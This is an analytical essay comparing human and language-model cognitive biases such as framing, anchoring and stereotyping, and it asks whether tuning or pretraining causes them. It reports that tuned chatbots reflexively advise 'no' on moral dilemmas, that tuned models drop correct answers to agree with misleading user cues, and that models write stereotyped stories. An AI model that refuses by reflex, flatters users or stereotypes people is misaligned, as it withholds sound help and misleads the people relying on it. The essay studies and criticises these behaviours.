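Like people, all six models in the table favoured the gamble more when the problem was worded in terms of deaths, but Zhang and Ma say only Qwen 2.5 Max reproduced the framing effect. They seem to require a reversal of preference rather than just a shift. People's average rose from 2.85 to 3.84 and Qwen's from 1.00 to 3.67, while every other model's average stayed below 3.2 under both wordings. If the scale ran from 1 to 6, only people and Qwen crossed its midpoint of 3.5.

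For advice, the size of the shift matters even when the preference doesn't reverse. Averaging with DeepSeek V3.1 would reduce people's shift from 0.99 to about 0.57, and averaging with Qwen 2.5 Max would increase it to 1.83.

A second comparison also found a model that was much more sensitive to framing than people were. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 548 people chat with a bot and then face one of three framing problems. Some first answered easy yes-or-no questions about their preferences, while others had to compare options whose details depended on earlier messages. The researchers gave models each person's demographic details and the conversation up to the choice, and asked them to respond as a participant in the study.

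They measured the shifts with *Cohen's h*, which expresses the difference between two percentages on a scale from 0 to about 3.14. On this scale, the swing from 72% to 22% in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment is about 1.05. On a similar problem about risky choices, people shifted by 0.21 after the easy conversation and 0.73 after the demanding one. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, shifted by 1.77 and 2.45.

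A shift of 0.73 corresponds to 68% of people choosing an option under one wording and 32% under the other, if the two percentages are equally far from 50%. On the same assumption, a shift of 2.45 corresponds to 97% and 3%. A person who asked GPT-4.1 for a second opinion would almost always get the answer that the wording favoured.

Human shifts also range from 0.21 to 1.05 in these experiments. Whether a model's shift counts as similar to people's or larger therefore depends partly on which people the researchers tested and what those people had been doing beforehand.

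The other two problems gave mixed results. One described the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. The change of unit shifted people by 0.29 after the easy conversation and 0.14 after the demanding one, and it shifted GPT-4.1 by 0.65 and 0.24. The other problem offered a choice between a car and public transport, with or without a message about sustainability. The message shifted GPT-4.1 by about 2 after both conversations, and it shifted people by 0.23 and 0.57. However, the message gives a reason to take public transport, so a shift here may be a sensible response.

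An adviser isn't normally asked to impersonate the person it advises, and asking a model to do so might create a bias it would not otherwise show. When Pilli and Nallur gave GPT-4.1 the choice problem alone, without a role or a conversation, its choices still showed biases. When they told it to act as a human who is highly susceptible to framing and other biases, its shifts on the risky-choice problem fell to 0.69 and 0.81, closer to people's. The large framing effect was evidently not just an exaggerated imitation of a human participant.

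Reasoning before answering seems to reduce framing bias, though not in every model. In the tests by Knipper and colleagues, o4-mini gave the biased answer to framing questions only 6% of the time. Models of the same size and family allow a fairer comparison. Qwen2.5-32B gave biased answers 40% of the time, while a reasoning model that DeepSeek derived from the same family gave them 14% of the time. But a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Llama, Meta's family of models, gave biased answers almost as often as the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B (28% against 30%).

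### Anchoring

In Zhang and Ma's experiment, people who saw the low anchor estimated on average that Africa has 26 countries, and those who saw the high anchor estimated 48. Gemma and Qwen 2.5 Max did not need to estimate, and gave the correct answer, 54, more than 99% of the time after either anchor. DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 30 after the low anchor and 45 after the high one, a gap about two-thirds as large as the human one.

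The pattern was similar on a question about redwoods. People's answers averaged 166 after the low anchor and 839 after the high one. The models' averages all lay between 316 and 427, and no model's average shifted more than about an eighth as much as people's did. A person who doesn't know the answer to such a question would benefit from using a model's answer.

People also ask models to estimate things that nobody has written down, such as what a particular house will sell for. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, created 100 new questions that models could not simply answer from memory. DeepSeek-R1 drafted candidates, and people selected those with answers that could be verified but that models were unlikely to know. For 60 of the questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor,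 such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then give its own estimate. The researchers ran most models 100 times with a low anchor and 100 times with a high one.

They measured the effect with the *anchor index*, the gap between the two median estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors have no effect, and an index of 1 means estimates move as far as the anchors do. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. Huang and colleagues cite human studies with values of about 0.4 to 0.6.

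| Model | Anchor index |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 |

When models have to estimate, an anchor shifts their answers about as much as it shifts people's, or somewhat less. The comparison is rough because the human values come from other questions, and the index can vary a lot between questions, as the wheel of fortune shows. The researchers also ignored the sign of the index, so a model that moved away from an anchor would still count as anchored. The results tentatively suggest that advice from the better models would weaken people's anchoring on unfamiliar questions but not remove it, if the model sees the same anchor. If the user leaves the anchor out of the prompt, it would not affect the model's estimate.

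Each of the other 40 questions followed an irrelevant number. For example, the model might read that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then have to estimate the weight of a pelican. Qwen3 showed a clear effect on only 5% of these questions, while the two smallest models showed one on more than 60%. This part of the experiment has no human baseline.

The two reasoning models had the lowest anchor indices of the 11 models tested, but they are also much larger than most of the others, so reasoning may not be the cause. In Knipper and colleagues' comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the reasoning model gave biased answers to anchoring questions 27% of the time and the ordinary one 28%. Reasoning may reduce anchoring less than it reduces framing effects. A model can correct for wording by working out that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome, but identifying an anchor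 does not provide the right number.

### Have the models seen the problems before?

The classic problems appear in textbooks, articles and websites, so models' training data probably includes them many times, along with the usual results. A model might repeat the answers that people gave in the published study and look more biased than it would on a new problem, or it might reproduce the correct answer, as with the number of African countries, and look less biased. Pilli and Nallur acknowledge that the first effect may be present in their results, because the problems they adapted are widespread in existing datasets.

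Valencia-Clavijo tried to avoid the problem by varying the original anchoring question. He asked, for example, about the share of United Nations members that are in Asia or that are French-speaking, and replaced the anchors 10 and 65 with other pairs 55 points apart. He used the original question as a check and left it out of the overall results. He calculated the probability each model assigned to every percentage from 0 to 100. This gives an expected answer without the randomness of collecting individual replies.

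The six models tested were small and already old, among them GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. Most of the shifts were still towards the anchor, though their size varied considerably between models. A model trained on many accounts of anchoring experiments might recognise the format even when the countries and numbers are new. But repeating the original study's answers would not produce these results, because the new questions have different answers.

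This, together with the new questions from Huang and colleagues, makes it unlikely that models show anchoring only because they memorized a famous experiment. In fact, the effect looks smaller than it is when the famous question is put to models that know the answer. Zhang and Ma suggest going further and using invented facts, which no model could have read.

The objection is stronger for framing. Knipper and colleagues wrote new framing scenarios, but they counted biased answers and did not compare the size of the models' shift with people's. The studies with a human baseline used the disease problem or close variants of it. They show that models respond to framing in those problems, but the shift might be quite different when a user describes a decision in her own words.

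### Stereotyping

The Linda problem is the only test in the table on which all six models shifted in the human direction and four shifted more than people did. Zhang and Ma suggest that biases of this kind persist because the description makes a typical continuation more likely. A model that has learned which words go together will tend to connect Linda with feminism, whether or not the answer makes sense as a probability.

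Models varied much more on the engineers and lawyers problem, where having 70 engineers in the group instead of 30 should multiply the odds that the person described is an engineer by 5.4, whatever the description. In Zhang and Ma's data, people gave the group's composition far too little weight. Their average probability rose from 52% to 68%, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.9.

The averages for gpt-oss-120b imply a factor of 1.9 as well, a close match with people. Gemma neglected the composition of the group even more, with a factor of 1.3. DeepSeek V4-Flash came closer to the correct value, at 3.7, and the other three were between 4.9 and 5.4. (The factors are approximate because they come from average probabilities.)

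DeepSeek V3.1 reached 5.4 by answering almost exactly 30% and 70%. It avoided the human error of giving the description too much weight, but it apparently ignored the description, which should also count if it fits engineers better than lawyers. The two errors would then be in opposite directions, so an average of the human and model answers could be better than either.

The results of tests for social stereotypes depend on how researchers ask. The most direct method is a multiple-choice question in which one answer relies on a stereotype. Recent models do very well on these. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus on BBQ, a widely used test of this type.

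Le Jeune and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI-testing company Giskard, used an association test instead. They asked 23 recent models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, to write short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model chose everything else. Other models then extracted the main characters' remaining traits from about 650,000 stories.

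The researchers looked for characteristics that appeared together unusually often. Suppose 5% of all characters work in finance, but 15% of Jewish characters do. The ratio of 15% to 5%, called the *lift*, is 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. They asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to judge whether these associations reinforced harmful stereotypes.

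Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that people rated as harmful. Twelve of the 23 models connected Jewish characters with financial professions, and all 23 connected non-binary characters with the arts. Larger and more capable models did no better. The models that perform almost perfectly on direct questions about stereotypes still use them when the question is about something else.

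People did not write stories for comparison, so it's unclear whether theirs would contain more or fewer stereotypes. Some indirect evidence suggests that the models reproduce the stereotypes of particular societies. About half of the occurrences of harmful associations were limited to one or two of the ten languages, and they tended to concern groups that are minorities where the language is spoken. Users who write in their own language may therefore receive the stereotypes that are common around them, which would be a shared bias.

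The same 23 models also rated how harmful the associations were. Their ratings broadly agreed with people's (a correlation of 0.62), but the models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did and stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income as less harmful. An editor who asked a model to check a text for stereotypes would get a stricter review than her own on gender and a more lenient one on age.

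Employers might rely on such advice. In the stories, an administrative support job was associated with a female character in all ten languages, and manual trades were associated with men. A model with these associations might rate a man as less suited to an administrative job. But it might also treat a man's and a woman's applications equally when it compares them, as it does on multiple-choice tests, or favour the man if its developers have trained it to resist the stereotype. To find out, an experimenter would have to give employers and models applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group, and compare their preferences.

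Knipper and colleagues also tested for a related error, the tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances. In one example, a highly qualified candidate seems irritable at an interview, and concluding that the candidate is a poor fit counts as biased. Across all scenarios of this type, GPT-4.1 gave biased answers 11% of the time, o4-mini 34% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. The reasoning model, o4-mini, did worse than GPT-4.1 on these scenarios, although it did far better on framing.

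### Average people and particular people

When researchers say that a model has human-like biases, they may mean that it shows an effect on average, that it shows the effect on the same problems as people, or that it predicts how a given person will answer. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

The results on framing and the Linda problem support the claim about averages, but it is less certain whether the effects occur on the same problems. Pilli and Nallur tested three framing problems and three on *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever option is already in place. They tested each problem after the easy conversation and after the demanding one, which gave 12 comparisons. People showed a statistically significant bias in six of the 12. With a minimal instruction to act as a participant, GPT-4.1 matched people on the presence or absence of bias in nine.

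The three mismatches were framing problems on which GPT-4.1 showed a bias and people did not. People did shift in the usual direction, but the shifts were too small to be significant with only about 45 participants per wording. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model that reasons before answering, matched people in four cases. A model that always showed a bias, or never did, would have matched them in six. GPT-5 therefore imitates people poorly, but it may still be biased, because a bias that only the model shows lowers the score as much as one that only people show.

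Counting matches also hides differences in the size of a bias. Zhang and Ma count Qwen 2.5 Max as reproducing the anchoring effect on the redwood question, although its average answer rose by 2 while people's rose by 673. The shift of 2 was statistically significant because there were about two thousand answers, but a model whose answers shift so little would be an excellent adviser on this question.

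The claim about individual people is the hardest to support, and the results for the digital twins did not support it, even though each model had a detailed profile of the person. For each task, Zhang and Ma calculated the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins ranked people perfectly, for example from most to least inclined to gamble, and 0 would mean that they did no better than chance. Across the six models, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.04 for the disease problem, from 0.01 to 0.07 for anchoring, and from −0.03 to 0.03 for the Linda problem.

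These values are compatible with the large average shifts. If Zhang and Ma had pooled the answers to both wordings of the disease problem, the shifts alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.3 for Qwen 2.5 Max, so the figures evidently compare people who read the same wording. Among the people who read about lives saved, Qwen's average was 1.00, so almost every twin gave the same answer. Qwen reproduced the effect of the wording on the group without predicting which people would be cautious.

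Other measures can make such predictions look better than they are. On the disease problem, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.74 for accuracy but had a correlation of 0.001. A twin that gives everyone a typical answer will be fairly close to most people's answers without distinguishing one person from another. Pilli and Nallur found that GPT-4.1 predicted 60% of individual choices correctly on their risky-choice problem and 48% on the restaurant problem, where guessing would achieve 50%. Replacing the participants' replies in the earlier conversation with random text hardly changed the model's accuracy, which suggests that it made little use of them.

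Part of the failure may come from people's inconsistency, since nobody can reliably predict the answers of someone who responds to the disease problem differently from one day to the next. But the twins did better on some other tasks, including the pricing task, where the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. The method can therefore detect differences between people when the profile is relevant to those differences.

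A model's errors can still be correlated with a person's despite these low correlations. Zhang and Ma compared different people on the same problem, whereas error correlation concerns the same person on different problems. If a user and a model both react to framing, their errors will be correlated across a mix of problems framed as gains and losses, as they are across a mix of high and low anchors, even if the model has no information about how the user differs from other people.

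## Where the shared biases come from

Suppose a doctor and a language model both miss a case of pneumonia. They may have relied on the same misleading evidence, such as an X-ray report that belongs to another patient. The case may be hard for anyone, because the symptoms are faint and resemble those of a cold. Or the model may have learned the error from people, such as doctors whose notes show that they tend to overlook pneumonia in young patients.

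A person and the model advising them can make the same error because both relied on a wrong report, because the case is hard, or because the model learned the error from people. Each cause has a different remedy. A wrong report would mislead even an adviser that had learned nothing from people, so someone has to check the report. A hard case calls for another test or a more capable adviser. An error learned from people might disappear with different training.

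Differences in case difficulty alone can noticeably correlate the errors of a doctor and a model. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The doctor and the model each err on 5% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones, independently within each group, so each errs on 25% of cases overall. If their errors were independent across all cases, they would coincide on about 6% of them. Instead they coincide on about 10%, a correlation of 0.21, even though neither learned from the other.

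Experiments with two versions of a problem avoid some of this ambiguity. Both wordings of the disease problem contain the same facts, so difficulty cannot explain why people and models shift in the same direction. But a model could still share a bias with people without having learned it from them. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that many models process each word using only the words before it, which can make the order of the options matter regardless of the training data. People are also sensitive to order. To show that a model learned a bias from people, researchers have to change its training and see whether the bias changes.

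### Before and after tuning

The simplest such comparison is between a pretrained model and the same model after tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for three biases. The *certainty effect* is a preference for a sure outcome over a risky one that is worth more on average, such as $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, people may accept that "some diamonds are transparent" follows from "all diamonds are gems" and "some gems are transparent", though it doesn't. The *decoy effect* occurs when adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular.

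The scores below are the models' shifts, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift in the human direction.

| | Certainty effect | Belief bias (invalid arguments) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3, tuned on instructions | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3, also tuned on human ratings | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| T5, tuned on instructions | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.05 |
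| Mistral, tuned on instructions | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Tuning seems to create these biases or make them much stronger, though the results for the decoy effect were mixed. OpenAI did not publish the details of the GPT-3 versions, so they may differ in more than their tuning.

A score near zero doesn't mean that a pretrained model judges well, however. These models continue a text and often don't answer the question, so the researchers had to compare the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers. In the decoy problems, pretrained GPT-3 almost always favoured whichever option came last, so it had little chance to show a human bias. When the researchers put a few sample questions before the problem to show the format, pretrained Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. The pretrained model may therefore have had the bias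 all along. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low.

### Swapping the tuning data

In a second study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of the pretrained model, the tuning data and chance. They used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the datasets that developers had used to tune them. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, while T5's, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks.

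The researchers first tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan, three times each, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. Any differences between the three runs are therefore due to chance. Then they swapped the collections, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, also three times each. They measured 32 biases in every resulting model to give it a bias profile, and tested whether the profiles were more alike among models with the same pretraining or among models with the same tuning data.

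Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. By the average distances they report, the bias profiles of two models with different pretraining were 12% further apart than those of two models with the same pretraining. For tuning data, the difference was only 4%. Both effects are small, however, compared with the total variation between models.

Individual biases also behave differently. The table gives four of them, averaged over the three runs, with positive scores in the human direction.

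| | Framing | Anchoring | Loss aversion | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| OLMo tuned on Flan | 0.47 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| T5 tuned on Tulu-2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| T5 tuned on Flan | 0.11 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Framing depends on the pretrained model and hardly changes with the tuning data. *Loss aversion*, giving losses more weight than equal gains, depends instead on the tuning data. It appears in both models after tuning on Tulu-2 and in neither after tuning on Flan. Anchoring seems to depend on the pretrained model, but much of that could be chance, since the three runs of T5 on Tulu-2 scored 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01.

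To save computing time, the researchers used a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They also used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. This lighter tuning may have preserved more of the pretrained model's profile than full tuning would have. The fully tuned T5 released by its developers scored 0.44 on framing and the released OLMo scored 0.35, so the large gap in the table does not appear between these versions. However, six fully tuned models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral also had more similar profiles when they shared their pretraining.

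Even a clear effect of the pretrained model on biases would not show that human writing caused them, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text. Training the same model from scratch on different texts would be a better test, but Itzhak and colleagues considered it too expensive.

### Do the two studies conflict?

*Instructed to Bias* and *Planted in Pretraining* make different comparisons, which may explain why the first seems to attribute the biases to tuning and the second does not. The earlier study, *Instructed to Bias*, compares untuned models with tuned ones. The later one mainly compares tuned models with each other, so a bias that any kind of tuning brings out would appear in all of them and would not count as an effect of the tuning data. For the same reason, a bias that both OLMo and T5 had learned from human writing would not make their bias profiles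 differ.

Belief bias shows how both findings can be true. On valid arguments, pretrained OLMo and T5 scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03), while the released tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, OLMo's average score remained negative and T5's remained positive, although T5's was only 0.08. Tuning made the bias visible, and the pretrained model influenced its direction. OLMo's bias was the opposite of the human one, so its advice would not have repeated this error.

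*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), a study of moral advice, gives tuning a larger role. It compared people with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The first experiment gave 285 Americans and the models 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). People often have an *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would help more people, and the models had a stronger one.

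The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. They might advise against leaving a meeting to help a roommate, and also against staying. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, reversing the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7.

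To find the source, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur's result is the most informative, because a pretrained model might lack a bias only because it responds poorly to questions, whereas Centaur's developers trained it to choose as people do in experiments. So the biases depend strongly on the kind of tuning, and not every kind produces them. Tulu-2 and Flan are both collections of helpful answers, which may be why swapping them had less effect.

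Human judgments about how a chatbot should behave may have caused the models' tendency to say "no", though people barely have this bias themselves. Raters may have preferred cautious replies. Training on human judgments can therefore give a model a bias that its users don't share, and in that case a person's opinion could help correct the model's.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found a similar contrast on questions with misleading cues, such as a remark that "C is the answer". They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the one the cue suggested. Pretrained Llama did this 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo showed the same pattern. These results support the view that tuning makes models more responsive to irrelevant parts of a prompt,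 although the errors are not the classic biases and some amount to agreeing with the user.

Qwen was the exception, as its pretrained version gave way 5,580 times, more often than its tuned one. This may be because its developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, although Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation. If it is right, a bias that began in tuning can reach a later model through its pretraining data, which makes the distinction between the two stages less clear for newer models.

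Human ratings could also pass on errors more directly. Developers commonly train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that raters' systematic errors become part of the reward model and that the language model may then reproduce or amplify them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) and still found biases related to length, overconfidence and agreement with the user. But tuning can also weaken human-like errors. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors that earlier GPT models made had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

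### Errors that related models have in common

If shared training produces shared errors, models with a common origin should make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* using multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In another collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks.

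Models with common origins agreed more often. In the larger collection, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. In the smaller collection, two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreed 5 percentage points more often when both were wrong in the larger collection and 13.5 points more often in the smaller one. Sharing a company was associated with an increase of only 2 points in the smaller collection. A second leading chatbot may therefore give less independent advice than its different brand name suggests.

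This doesn't show that the errors of better models also move closer to people's, because the study did not record people's wrong answers to these questions, and models could agree with each other on errors that no person would make. Agreement above the random level also doesn't prove that errors were inherited, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of all errors and the other two attract 15% each, two judges who err independently will still choose the same one 54% of the time. People and models might both choose the tempting option without either having learned from the other.

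Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong, two accurate models may both give the correct answer, and the scoring will count this as a shared error.

### When human labels count as the truth

For many tasks, human judgments are the only answers to check a model against. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with labels the researchers had assigned by hand. They note that such judgments are subjective. It is common to treat human labels as the correct answers, but this can hide biases that people and models share.

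Suppose human raters score men 10 points too high for manual jobs, and a model does the same. The model's measured error is its score minus the human score, so the two biases cancel and the model appears to have no error. An unbiased model would appear to score men 10 points too low. Someone choosing between the two would pick the model that repeats the raters' mistake. Training the unbiased model on the human scores would push it towards the same mistake.

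Testing a model against human ratings also hides the errors they share on individual cases. If a rater and a model both misjudge a résumé, the test shows only that they agree. It cannot measure how strongly the errors of people and models are correlated, because it assumes that the people made none.

Human labels can also make models look more alike than they are. If a rater scores one résumé much too low, every model that judges it correctly will appear to score it too high. If the errors of two models and a rater are all independent and equally large, the models' measured errors will have a correlation of 0.5, which comes entirely from the rater. In the résumé task, the correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and some of this may come from errors in the labels.

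In a related experiment, Kim and colleagues graded other models on the multiple-choice questions using one model's answers as the key, even though the correct answers were known. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, because their wrong answers were marked right when the judge had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, which lost marks for being right where the judge was wrong. Human labellers would likewise overrate a model that makes their mistakes and underrate one that makes fewer.

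Comparing answers to two versions of a question avoids the problem because it needs no answer key. Maier, who worked on the study of moral advice, told Dolan that ratings of a model's replies are not enough to detect biases, and recommended testing for inconsistent responses instead. In medicine and lending, researchers can sometimes wait for an outcome, such as a biopsy result or a missed payment, and use it instead of a human judgment.

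### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers can also train models without human labels. When a program checks the solution to a mathematics problem, the model is not rewarded for repeating a rater's mistake. This might weaken human-like biases, but the evidence is indirect.

An early hint came from GPT-4, whose training included mathematics problems intended to improve its reasoning. *Instructed to Bias* reports that GPT-4's belief bias for invalid arguments was 0.41, compared with 0.47 for the latest version of GPT-3 under the same conditions, and that its certainty effect was 0.20, compared with 0.43. But one form of the decoy effect was stronger in GPT-4, at 0.38 compared with 0.00. The two models differ in many other ways, and the paper does not attribute the improvement to the mathematics problems.

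Reasoning models provide a more recent comparison, because developers train them heavily on problems with checkable answers. In tests by Knipper and colleagues, a reasoning model based on Qwen was much less prone to framing than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, but no less prone to anchoring. Kraishan found no general advantage for reasoning models. He gave models 30 management scenarios covering six biases and measured the average size of their shifts in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.28, and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.25. Qwen3 scored 0.30 with reasoning and 0.29 without. His other two pairs, from Anthropic and OpenAI, essentially compared a model with its reasoning switched on and off, which tests the effect of longer reasoning rather than training.

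More surprisingly, only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Framing shifted them in the opposite direction in all seven models, although the scenarios came from the same collection on which OLMo had shown a large human-like framing effect. These results are tentative because there were only five scenarios per bias. If they hold up, advice from these models might partly offset people's framing bias on such decisions, but would still reinforce their anchoring. Reasoning training is unlikely to have caused the reversal, since the ordinary models showed it too. But the ordinary models may also have been trained on mathematics and code, so training on checkable answers could still have contributed.

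None of these studies measured the biases of one model immediately before and after training on checkable answers, with everything else held constant. Such training also may not remove every bias, because it discourages an error only when the error leads to a wrong answer on a training problem. Belief bias can do that in a logic exercise. Anchoring is less likely to, because few mathematics problems present an irrelevant number and then ask the model to guess an unrelated quantity.

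## Do people and models fail on the same cases?

A model that learned a bias from people may still fail on different cases than they do. Several teams have compared how people and models did on the same forecasts, test questions, medical diagnoses and news headlines. The people answered without seeing the model's answers, so these comparisons show how much the errors overlap before the model's advice can influence anyone.

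### Three measures of overlap

Suppose a doctor and a model each grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 in eight patients.

| Patient | Correct grade | Doctor | Model | Doctor's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
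| 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 | +2 |

The *Q-statistic* depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Here both are right on three patients and both are wrong on three. Only the doctor is right on one patient, and only the model on another. Q compares the product of the first two counts with the product of the last two:

Q = (3 × 3 − 1 × 1)/(3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 0.8

Q is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if one of the two is never right where the other is wrong. It is usually higher than an ordinary correlation. For these patients, scoring each answer as 1 or 0 and correlating the scores gives 0.5. A Q of 0.8 is therefore not equivalent to a ρ of 0.8 in the formula for averages.

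*Agreement when both are wrong* is the share of joint failures on which the two give the same wrong answer. In the example it is one in three, because the doctor and the model both choose grade 2 for patient 6 but differ on patients 7 and 8. Kim and colleagues used this measure to compare models. It matters to someone seeking advice because, when two answers differ, that person can tell that at least one is wrong.

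The third measure, the error correlation ρ, accounts for the size and direction of numerical errors. It is only 0.16 here. The doctor and the model often fail on the same patients, but on patient 8 the doctor's grade is too low and the model's is too high, so their average would be close to the truth.

### Forecasts of events and experiments

Byun and Wilder calculated the correlation between people's and models' errors in two sets of real forecasts. Experts' and GPT-5's errors had a correlation of 0.963 on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events on topics such as market prices and political violence. The correlation was 0.216 between the errors of people and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, in predictions about 43 survey experiments in the social sciences.

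When an event either happens or doesn't, part of every forecaster's error comes from the event itself, so the first figure, a correlation of 0.963, doesn't reflect shared misjudgments alone. If it did, GPT-5 would be nearly useless as a second opinion on such questions, because two equally good judges with errors that highly correlated are worth only 1.02 independent ones.

Suppose a share price has a 50% chance of rising. Two forecasters estimate this probability with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a variance of 0.01). A rise counts as 1 and a fall as 0. If the price rises, both forecasts are about 0.5 too low, and if it falls, both are about 0.5 too high. This shared part of the error has a variance of 0.25, so the total variance of each forecaster's error is 0.26 and the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26 = 0.96. The forecasters share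 no misjudgment, yet their errors correlate almost as strongly as those of the experts and GPT-5. With a true probability of 90%, the correlation would still be 0.90.

Averaging is still worthwhile in this example. It lowers the total squared error only from 0.26 to 0.255, but that halves the avoidable part. If the forecasters had made identical misjudgments, the correlation would have been 1 instead of 0.96, and averaging would have achieved nothing. On questions like these, a very small difference in the correlation can determine whether a second opinion is useful.

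The gap between the two forecasts is easier to interpret. Whatever the outcome, the squared error of their average is lower than the mean of their squared errors by a quarter of the squared gap.

The reported errors are also large enough to cast doubt on the figure of 0.963. Byun and Wilder report a mean squared error of 0.514 for the experts and 0.451 for GPT-5, but someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. The randomness of the events can account for at most 0.25 of the experts' error. The rest would have to come from forecasts that were typically about 50 points away from the true probability, which is hard to believe of experts.

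The paper's appendix describes the questions and the forecasters but does not explain the high errors. When Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its error fell to 0.216, although reversing sensible forecasts should make them worse. One possible explanation for both the high errors and this drop is that some outcomes in the data were reversed or matched to the wrong questions. This is a guess, but such a mistake would also inflate the correlation, because a wrong outcome gives both forecasters the same large error.

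Byun and Wilder also rescaled the human forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible, which lowered the forecasts' error to 0.154. Rescaling can correct for both reversed outcomes and ordinary overconfidence, so the improvement doesn't show what caused the high errors. Until someone explains them, the correlation of 0.963 is weak evidence that experts and GPT-5 misjudge the same events.

The survey experiments provide a better test because the forecasters predicted the size of an effect rather than whether something would happen. But every experiment measures its effect with some sampling error, which enters the errors of everyone who predicted it and so contributes to the correlation. A sampling error with a standard deviation of about 0.06, in the units of the forecasts, could produce the whole correlation of 0.216 even if people and the model shared no misjudgments.

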